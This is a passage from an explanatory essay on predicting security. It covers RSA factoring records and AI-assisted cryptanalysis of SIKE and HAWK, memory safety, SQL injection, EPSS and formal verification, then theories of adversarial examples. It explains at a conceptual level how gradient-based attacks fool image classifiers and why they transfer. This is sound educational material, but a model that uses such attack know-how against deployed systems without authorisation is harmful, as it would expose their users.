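The new records were surprising mainly for their timing. A straight line through the records of 2009 and February 2020 reaches about 868 bits in September 2026. Lu's result is close to that line, while Weis's came almost five years early. But the date of a record depends on who has spare machines and is willing to write the software, and the formula accounts for neither. AI agents made writing the software much easier.

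The formula gives a new, testable forecast that breaking a 1,024-bit key with Weis's software should take about 900 GPU-years, or a month on about 11,000 GPUs. Ivezic reports that Weis thinks many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break such keys.

Attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys may already take less computation. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the agents had found more efficient ways to forge signatures and to factor keys at that length. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) puts the reduction at a factor of 3.5. In factoring, a reduction of that size would make a 1,024-bit key about as weak as a key 50 bits shorter used to be.

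Kovacs adds that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2,048-bit key is 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit record. Lenstra and Verheul's warning applies here, because the formula's missing term makes the ratio too high over such a long range. But the ratio would have to be too high by a factor of many millions before this method endangered 2,048-bit keys.

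### When an assumption collapses

All these forecasts assume that attackers will keep using something like the number field sieve. Lenstra and Verheul acknowledged that "a single bright idea" could ruin a system, and gave the example of knapsack cryptosystems, which were popular until a new type of attack broke them in the 1980s.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys that was supposed to resist quantum computers, was also broken in 2022. It had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process for such methods. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key of the smallest proposed size in about an hour on one processor core. The designers had meant that size to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. The attack broke the largest size in less than a day, so longer keys did not solve the problem. It used a theorem from 1997 and extra information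 that SIKE's users had to publish.

HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, failed less completely. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so an attack that should take 2^128 steps would take about 2^64. Longer keys could in principle make up the loss, but would make the scheme slower and bulkier. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

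A forecast of the computation needed to break RSA can be off by a factor of 3 or 60 and still be useful, because it describes a known method that people have measured at many key lengths. An improvement to the method somewhat reduces the computation needed at every length, and users can respond with longer keys. The estimates for SIKE also assumed a known method, but the computation needed for a new attack grew so slowly with key length that the old estimates became irrelevant. A curve fitted to the success of jailbreaks could become irrelevant in the same way if someone finds a new method.

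The cost curve for factoring has changed once, when the number field sieve overtook the quadratic sieve. The number field sieve's work grows more slowly with the length of the number, but Schneier estimated that it was only a little over 10 times faster at 512 bits. Its advantage increases with length, so users had years to respond. The cost of attacking other systems may change with less warning. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best attacks on AES with 5, 6 and 7 rounds take roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 steps. Extrapolating from the first two figures would badly underestimate the third.

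No formula predicts when a cryptographic assumption will fail, so the best available guide is how often assumptions have failed before. Fluri and colleagues collected 183 candidates from four NIST competitions, excluding every winner except AES. Practical attacks exist on 47 of them, and all of those except SIKE had dropped out by the end of the second round. Surviving two rounds is therefore encouraging, but this record mostly reflects the work of human attackers. When Fluri and colleagues had five AI models attack schemes, each model broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes for which the researchers had found no published practical attack. One model also found an error in the published security proof of the KINDI scheme.

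Refuting a famous assumption need not change the forecast for a particular key. In October 2026 Anthropic and others published computer-checked refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve. Within a day, Rousseau's *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (2026) used part of the same method to prove a new upper limit on the time needed to factor any number without relying on chance. The previous limit grew roughly as N^(1/5), while the new one grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. But the number field sieve's heuristic formula already grows that slowly, and Rousseau's proof leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives no running time for a real key. Rumours that AI companies can break RSA spread in November, but America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026) found no published method and no demonstration on a key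 of realistic size.

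## How software security moved from single bugs to classes of bugs

Cryptographers can estimate the work needed to factor a key because they know which method an attacker will probably use. Attackers of ordinary software usually look for a vulnerability, a mistake in the code that gives them some advantage, and nobody can calculate how long that search will take. Engineers have therefore tried to rule out whole classes of mistakes, and have turned to statistics for the classes they could not rule out.

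### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) described an expert panel's view of what a hostile user with a legitimate account could do. "Tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system and report its flaws, had succeeded in every attempt the panel knew of. Anderson argued that even if a team found nothing, the system's security would still be unknown, because the result depends on who is on the team.

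Anderson's alternative was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a file, program or device against a list of what each user may do. For example, a payroll clerk's program might be allowed to read the salary file but not to change it. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every access goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

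An engineer can apply these requirements to a design before anyone builds it. Anderson applied them to an existing Honeywell computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of GCOS ran with that check suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf. This broke the second requirement. Counting GCOS as part of the monitor would have broken the third, because GCOS contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Anderson could therefore conclude, without knowing which flaw the next attacker would use, that nobody had a sound basis for calling the system secure. The requirements give no estimate of how many flaws there are or how long an attacker would need to find one.

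The concept also relies on Anderson's assumptions that the system correctly identifies its users, that guards protect the building and that the hardware works. It doesn't stop a dishonest programmer from planting a backdoor while writing the monitor.

### Eight design principles

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection into computer systems. We can use each principle to draw a modest conclusion about a system that has been designed but not built.

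| Principle | Rule for the designer | What an engineer can infer in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection code small and simple | Reviewers can inspect all of it, whereas errors in a large design will escape notice because normal use rarely triggers them |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule allows it | A mistake will usually lock out a legitimate user, who will complain |
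| Complete mediation | Check every access | If the system relies on an old check, someone may keep access after losing permission |
| Open design | Keep the keys secret, not the design | A leaked design will not by itself let attackers in |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys | One stolen key will not be enough |
| Least privilege | Give each program only the access it needs | A hijacked program can do damage only within that access |
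| Least common mechanism | Share as few parts as possible between users | Any shared part may leak information from one user to another |
| Psychological acceptability | Make correct use easy | People will make mistakes if the rules differ from what they expect |

Saltzer and Schroeder thought of their design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one may still be safe, but someone should review that part carefully.

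Saltzer and Schroeder also considered estimating how much work an attack would take, but thought the idea applied only imperfectly to computers. A password of four letters has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. That is plenty against a person typing guesses, but a machine making a million guesses a second could try them all in less than half a second. An attacker who can't guess a password can also look for a programming error instead, and they saw no reliable way to estimate how long that takes.

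### How attackers use memory errors

For decades, many of the most serious programming errors have involved memory. Google (2024) reports that memory errors typically account for about 70% of vulnerabilities across the industry, and its engineers consider them more severe than most others.

Languages such as C and C++ largely leave it to the programmer to check that a program writes only to memory it has reserved. Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes for a user's name and copies in whatever the user types. If the user types 100 characters, the last 36 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow. The overwritten data may include the return address, the location of the instruction the processor will run when the current function ends. An attacker can put machine instructions in the "name" and change the return address to point to them, and the processor will then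 run the attacker's code with the program's privileges.

At first, engineers fixed overflows one at a time. Later they tried to make the remaining ones harmless by marking memory that holds data as non-executable, so the processor won't run anything stored there. Attackers responded by reusing code already in the program. By 1997 they could point the return address at an existing function. In 2007 Hovav Shacham showed that they could chain short fragments of ordinary code, each ending in a return instruction, to perform almost any computation.

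Control-flow integrity, which Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed in 2005, restricts attacks that reuse a program's own code. A tool lists in advance the jumps the program could legitimately make. The running program checks each jump and stops if the destination is not on the list. But the tool often can't tell exactly which destinations are legitimate, so it has to allow extra ones. In 2015 Carlini and others showed that attackers could take over some programs using permitted jumps alone. If an overflow can change a stored value such as "this user is an administrator", an attacker may not need any unusual jump.

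These defences made attacks harder but left the error in place. A memory-safe language prevents the error. In Java or Python, the system checks each access to a list against the list's length and blocks any that falls outside the list. Rust, a newer language meant for the same jobs as C++, also checks many properties before the program runs. For example, its compiler rejects code that might use memory after the program has given it up. An engineer can therefore predict that any future program in such a language will have no buffer overflows, provided the language's implementation works correctly.

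### What happened on Android

Android, Google's phone operating system, is the best-documented test of this prediction. Around 2019, its developers began to write more new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time that year.

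The number of memory errors fell along with their share, so growth in other vulnerabilities doesn't fully explain the smaller share. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory errors for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024 from the 27 found by September. Together with the percentages, these counts imply about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and about 114 in 2024. The new languages removed most of the memory-error class but apparently did little to reduce other kinds of vulnerability.

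The speed of the fall was surprising, because most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities have a half-life. If they last λ years on average before someone finds and fixes them, the share that remains after t years is

e^(−t/λ).

With an average lifetime of λ = 2.5 years, half of the vulnerabilities are gone after about 21 months, and new code has 7.4 times as many as five-year-old code. A study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which reduce that ratio to 3.4. In both cases, most memory errors are in recent code, so developers can remove most of the problem by changing how they write new code.

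Google simulated a codebase that doubles every six years and takes ten years to switch languages. In the simulation, memory errors fell steeply even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing, and Android's real errors fell slightly faster. This match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because Google published the simulation alongside the real data and chose inputs that resembled its own projects. The continued fall in 2025 is better evidence, though it confirms only the direction of the trend.

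The half-life also depends on how hard people search for old errors, and AI tools have made searching much easier. Android's November 2026 updates alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities of all kinds (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). That is more than the figures above imply for all of 2024, although the two counts may not cover the same components. A lifetime measured before 2024 may no longer be a good guide.

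Vander Stoep also reported that Android's developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. One case is very little data, but even if the true rate for Rust were five times higher, it would still be a thousand times lower than the rate for C and C++. Some of the gap may exist because people have had less time to search the Rust code.

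The one vulnerability came from "unsafe" Rust. Programmers can switch off some of the language's checks in marked blocks, and they need to do this for jobs such as controlling hardware. These blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines. If unsafe Rust were as error-prone as C, developers should have found about 200 vulnerabilities there. They found one, an overflow in an image library, and fixed it before release. Android's memory manager would have turned any attempt to exploit it into a crash.

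Safe code also depends on unsafe code underneath it. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes memory errors that a Microsoft team found in Rust's core and standard libraries. Programs written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them. Rust's memory safety guarantee therefore depends on a fairly small body of trusted code being correct. Anderson wanted the reference monitor to be small for the same reason.

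### SQL injection

Engineers found a similar remedy for SQL injection, a web-form attack that resembles prompt injection. The attack worked because many websites built database commands by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor typed.

Programmers first tried to filter out dangerous characters, such as quotation marks, but attackers found ways around the filters. With a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with blanks in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___". The database determines the command's structure before it fills in the blanks, so whatever a visitor types, it only looks for a customer with that name.

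SQL injection still happens because some programmers keep building commands by joining text together, and because a few parts of a command, such as the name of a table, usually can't be filled in through a placeholder. But a reviewer can look for the places where code joins text into a command without guessing what an attacker will type. Placeholders work because SQL has an exact grammar, which separates commands from values. A language model's input has no such grammar, although some designers of AI agents try to build a similar separation around the model.

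### Programming an unintended machine

Engineers could remove these classes without a general theory of exploitation. Thomas Dullien proposed one in 2017, in *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability*. His account begins with the machine the programmer intended. A ticket machine, for example, has a limited number of states, such as "waiting for money" and "printing", and fixed rules for moving between them. The program simulates this machine on a general-purpose computer, which has far more states.

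A bug can put the computer into a state that corresponds to no state of the machine the programmer intended. The program keeps running and applies its usual rules to data that no longer makes sense. Each further input changes that data, so the inputs act as instructions for an unintended computer, which Dullien called a "weird machine". An attacker exploits a bug by getting the program into such a state and then finding a sequence of inputs that does something the intended machine would never allow.

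The idea of a weird machine explains why attackers could still exploit programs after non-executable memory was introduced. The defence removed one way to program the weird machine but left many others. The idea also explains why some bugs only crash a program, since the weird machine may have too few useful instructions.

Dullien also used the theory to prove a result about a small program that stores secrets and returns each one only to someone who gives the right password. The attacker may change any one bit of the stored data, once, at any moment. One version of the program keeps its records in a chain, where each record holds the location of the next. By changing a location, the attacker can make the program treat the wrong data as a record and then extract secrets. Another version keeps the records in a plain table, which has no locations to corrupt. Dullien proved that an attacker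 of this version can do hardly better than guess passwords.

The program was tiny, and nobody has a comparable proof for a web browser. The theory also doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing, or designs that were insecure from the start.

### Forecasting vulnerabilities and exploits

For large programs, researchers have tried to predict the number of vulnerabilities statistically. One well-known model, by Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya, assumes that people find them at the rate

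dy/dt = A · y · (B − y),

where y is the number found so far, B is the total that people will ever find, and A is a constant. Discovery starts slowly, speeds up as the program becomes popular and slows down as the remaining bugs run out. In 2014 Fabio Massacci and Viet Hung Nguyen tested models of this kind on web browsers. A straight line gave the best predictions for the first 6 to 12 months after a release, and S-shaped curves like this one did better later. Unfortunately, the total B is hard to estimate until discoveries start to slow down, by which time the forecast is much less useful.

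It has been easier to forecast which known vulnerabilities attackers will use. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Every day, EPSS estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each known vulnerability in the next 30 days. The model is trained on past attacks and uses information such as the vendor, the type of flaw and whether exploit code is public.

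FIRST tested the EPSS scores from 1 October 2023 on 139,473 vulnerabilities, 3,852 of which attackers exploited over the next 30 days. It compared EPSS with a common rule of fixing every vulnerability that scores at least 7 out of 10 for severity.

| Rule | Share of all vulnerabilities to fix | Share of exploited ones fixed | Share of fixes that were for exploited ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of at least 7 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
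| EPSS of at least 10% | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

A company that followed EPSS would have considered fewer than 4,000 vulnerabilities instead of about 80,000, but it would have missed more than a third of the vulnerabilities that attackers used. This is a prediction with a measured error, and few results in machine learning security are as good. EPSS covers only vulnerabilities that someone has already reported, and FIRST's partners can count only the attacks they detect.

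The number of vulnerabilities recorded each year has recently become much harder to forecast. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The total had grown by about a fifth in 2025, and extending that trend would have given fewer than 60,000 for all of 2026. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

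The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has been steadier, at about 1.4% by VulnCheck's count, which differs from FIRST's. At a constant share, twice as many vulnerabilities means twice as many exploited ones. Engineers also can't use the figure to identify which 1,400 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities attackers will exploit.

### Proofs about programs

Formal verification offers the strongest kind of prediction about software. Someone writes an exact specification of what a program must or must never do, then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets it. A small, trusted proof checker checks every step.

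The best-known example is seL4, the kernel (innermost part) of an operating system. In 2009, its developers announced a proof that its C code follows its specification, which rules out buffer overflows, among other things. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, so each line needed more than 20 lines of proof on average. Few companies could do that much work, and almost none could repeat it with every update.

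AI has reduced the work needed to prove that software is secure. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

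The team started from the existing test programs, which run a library on one input after another and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they turned each test into a specification, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. There are about 2^537,000,000 such inputs, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in a widely used library for reading XML files.

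The proofs cover the 123 libraries only as used in single-threaded test programs compiled for RISC-V processors, which most phones and PCs don't use. They don't cover larger inputs or library code that the test programs never call, so a library could still be insecure in other uses. Even a library with no memory errors can give wrong answers or reveal a secret through its timing. For one compression routine in the Linux kernel, Claude went further and proved that it follows the published standard. Most of the new proofs establish a much simpler property than the seL4 proof does, so they aren't directly comparable to it.

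Some of these gaps may close soon. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. The proof covers one program, but it is about the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

A mistake in the specification is harder to fix with more computation. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that writing proofs now takes so little effort that deciding what to prove has become the main difficulty. They work for a verification company and have an interest in the argument, but it is hard to dispute, because a checker can confirm that a program meets its specification but can't detect omissions from the specification. Keles (2026), who is optimistic about formal verification, also warns in *Formal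 Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs.

### Which successes needed an exact specification?

The most reliable predictions in software security depend on a rule that a computer can check. Some of these rules are short. "Never write outside the memory you reserved" applies to both a game and a bank's payment system, so a language's designers can enforce it for everyone who uses the language. SQL's grammar works in much the same way. But a reference monitor needs a list of who may use what, and the proof for seL4 needed a full description of what the kernel should do. Dullien's theory also starts from a complete description of the intended machine.

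Nobody can write such a description for the main task of a learned model, such as recognising cats. Even if engineers write the surrounding program in Rust, prove that it never crashes and limit which files it may open, the classifier may still label a cat as a toaster.

The lp bound for images is the nearest equivalent to the memory rule. It requires that a tiny change to an image never alter the correct label, and a computer can test this without a definition of what the image shows. But a memory-safe language enforces its rule for every program, whereas even adversarial training leaves about a quarter of the standard test images vulnerable.

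*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examines deployed machine learning systems with millions of users, where even the basic precaution of rejecting bad inputs is difficult. Ordinary software can reject an input that breaks the rules, but a model's designers often can't tell whether a strange input is an attack or just something new in the world.

Many of the vulnerabilities that Evtimov and colleagues found were more familiar, because they came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it would process data they were never meant to handle. Engineers can specify and test that code in the usual way. Evtimov and colleagues also noticed that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system, and recommended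 that systems stop responding to anyone who sends several suspicious inputs. This makes attacks harder without requiring a precise definition of what a model should recognize.

Statistical forecasts don't need a specification of the program either, but they need a long record of comparable events. EPSS can learn from thousands of exploited vulnerabilities, each with a standard identifier, and no record of attacks on AI systems is nearly as good. A report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *On AI Security* describes how software companies went from hiring people to break into their programs, to analysing the code, to rating how carefully they develop it. According to the report, a similar approach will probably work for AI, but "we still don't get a security meter". A rating of how carefully a company develops software may well help a buyer choose a supplier, but it doesn't predict how often an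 attack on the product will succeed.

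## Theories of why adversarial examples exist

Nobody can trace an adversarial example to a mistake in the code, as an engineer can with a buffer overflow, so researchers have looked for causes in the structure of neural networks, the training data and the geometry of images. Most of their explanations fit the fact that tiny changes can fool a good classifier, but they imply different things about untested networks and attacks.

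A good explanation should also account for transfer. An image altered to fool one network often fools another, even if the second has a different design and was trained on different images. Attackers can exploit this by developing their attacks on a network of their own.

### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks were fragile because they were too linear. Early researchers had guessed that the cause was extreme nonlinearity.

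A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class according to whether the total is positive. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε should raise the pixels with positive weights and lower the others. The total then changes by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, every weight has magnitude 0.5, and ε is 0.01. The attack can move the total by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5, which is enough to turn a fairly confident −4 into +1. If the attacker instead changed each pixel by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes would cancel and the total would typically move by only about 0.16. The deliberate attack moves the total about 32 times as far (the square root of 1,000), and this ratio grows with the number of pixels.

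Goodfellow and colleagues drew two predictions from this. The first was that if a network is nearly linear around an image, an attacker should need only one step in the direction of the gradient's signs. In their tests on handwritten digits, one such step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, and it made a nonlinear network misclassify 89.4% of images. The second was that training on random noise should help very little against attacks, because random changes mostly cancel out. Networks trained with two kinds of noise still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked images, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

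However, attacks with many steps work better than attacks with one, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. If the loss were linear around an image, further steps could not improve on the first. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested linearity more directly. Many networks divide their inputs into regions and are linear within each one. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. In practice they lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

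This refutes the strict version of the explanation. A looser version may be true, because small changes can still add up if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. But this version leaves open how similar the slopes must be, so it can't predict which of two networks will be easier to fool.

### Geometry in high dimensions

A second group of theories holds that adversarial examples exist because inputs have so many dimensions. An image with n colour values is a point in n-dimensional space, and when n is large, distances behave differently from distances in two or three dimensions.

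Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, give a simple example in which points are scattered evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and a classifier separates the northern hemisphere from the southern. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so the square of its height above the equator averages 1/n. In 10,000 dimensions, at most 1% of points can be more than 0.1 above or below the equator. Nearly every point is therefore close to the boundary, and a small push can move it across, even though the classifier never makes a mistake.

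In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied two spheres in n dimensions, one inside the other. They proved that if a classifier gets a small, fixed share of one sphere wrong, a typical point on that sphere lies within roughly 1/√n of a mistake. Ali Shafahi and colleagues extended this kind of argument in 2019 to data of other shapes, provided the data are not packed too tightly into small regions.

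These theorems cover every classifier, which most explanations do not, but they have trouble explaining results on real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0% under attack. The best robust model in Bunzel's analysis is almost as accurate on unaltered images and still labels about three quarters correctly under attack. Both networks classify images with 3,072 colour values and make about the same number of mistakes on unaltered images, so neither the number of dimensions nor the ordinary error rate can explain why one is so much more robust.

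The theorems still hold, because they only set an upper limit on how robust a classifier can be. Real images may be too tightly clustered for that limit to matter. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the photographs in one class vary in only about 20 dimensions. A typical point on a unit sphere is about 0.22 from the plane of the equator in 20 dimensions, but only 0.018 from it in 3,072 dimensions.

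### More data and more parameters

In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues analysed an idealised problem in which each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. They proved that a learner may need only one example to classify new points accurately, but needs a number of examples that grows with √d to do so robustly. An estimate of a cloud's centre from a few points is slightly wrong in each coordinate. These errors mostly cancel on an ordinary point, but an attacker can alter the point so that they add up.

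Robust training benefits greatly from extra data, as the theorem suggests it should. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 500 million, most of them synthetic. Extra data seems to help much less without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, and ten times as many parameters reduced it by 13.4%. At that rate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would reduce attack success by only about 13%.

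Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a law in 2021 about the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. They measured fragility by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Then its Lipschitz constant must be at least roughly

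√(nd/p).

A network can fit the examples with about n parameters, but it needs about nd to fit them smoothly. The law therefore rules out a small, smooth network that fits noisy data perfectly. It assumes the data are spread out much as in the geometric theorems, and that the network's weights aren't enormous.

The law is hard to use for forecasting because nobody knows which value of d to use. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million if d is the full 3,072, but only 1 million if d is 20. Bartoldson and colleagues' networks had between 6 million and 316 million parameters, so all of them were large enough if d is 20, but most were too small if d is 3,072. Size is also necessary but not sufficient for robustness, so a huge network trained in the ordinary way may still fail on every attacked image without contradicting the law.

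### Patterns that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that an attacked network is often responding to patterns that do help predict the class. It defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. The feature is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to every image. A feature can be useful without being robust. For example, a faint texture might be more common in pictures of cats, but an attacker could add it to a picture of a dog without anyone noticing.

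Developers train a classifier to be accurate, so it learns any pattern that helps, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by training a network on images with the wrong labels:

1. They took an image, such as a dog, and picked a target class, such as "cat".
2. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network labelled it "cat".
3. They put the altered image into a new training set with the label "cat".
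4. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, yet the network trained on it labelled ordinary images well. In one version of the experiment, every dog had the label "cat", and each of the other classes also had one fixed wrong label. A network that relied on visible features would have labelled ordinary dogs as cats. The new network must have learned patterns that the attack had added, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats.

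Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images so that they contained mainly the features that a robust network uses. A new network trained on these images became fairly robust, although its training included no adversarial examples.

The theory can explain transfer, because two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same invisible patterns. It also implies that improving a network's accuracy won't by itself make the network robust, because useful but fragile patterns improve accuracy.

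Some adversarial examples do not use invisible features. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples of this kind, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. The relabelling experiment therefore shows that invisible features cause some adversarial examples, but not what share of them. The theory also gives no way to calculate how large a change an attacker will need.

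### Features that share dimensions

The newest explanations concern how a network represents features internally. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. If each list has 512 numbers, at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. ResNet-18, a standard network, uses 512 numbers to tell 1,000 classes apart, so some of its directions must overlap. Researchers use the term superposition for representing more features than a network has dimensions.

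Overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all the other features i.

The second part is usually small because few features are active in any one image. But suppose 50 features each overlap with "toaster" by 0.1. An attacker who increases each feature by 0.2 raises the reading for "toaster" by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, without adding anything that looks like a toaster. The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, but with pixels instead of features.

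Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic suggested in 2022 that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is linked to vulnerability to adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. Networks represent more features when each one is rarer, so Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features occurred. More superposition generally made the network easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped when features were arranged in opposite pairs. They also found that adversarial training reduced superposition.

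In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a method for changing the amount of superposition directly. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on robust versions of ResNet-18, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This is plausible, but activity that varies in fewer ways might also be easier to rebuild, whether or not the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis also found that an image altered by a many-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last group of layers as an unaltered image.

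Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used superposition to predict the attack itself. Their toy network squeezes its input into a few dimensions and then chooses a class. If E is the matrix that does the squeezing and w_s and w_t are the directions for the original class and the target class, the best small change to the input is proportional to

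Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

They compared this change with those that projected gradient descent found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. These high values are not very surprising, because the toy network is linear. Its gradient is already a weighted mixture of such differences between classes, so a gradient attack could hardly produce a change in any other direction.

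Their result on transfer is more informative. They trained networks from different random starting points and varied how features occurred together in the data. When features occurred independently, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When a stronger pattern forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. This suggests a usable prediction, that the more similarly two networks arrange their features, the more attacks will transfer between them.

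Superposition accounts for much less in realistic networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the final decision. They then measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the classes that were neither its source nor its target. The results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, were:

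| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The prediction works best for a network with too few dimensions to be very useful. When the toy network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks on the vision transformer still succeeded under the same condition, and the overlaps between classes predicted little about them. Superposition in earlier layers could be responsible, but Stevinson and colleagues measured it mainly in the last layer. They also trained networks without a narrow layer. The correlation was 0.14 with light weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, and rose to 0.79 when very strong weight decay reduced the network to about 6 effective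 dimensions.

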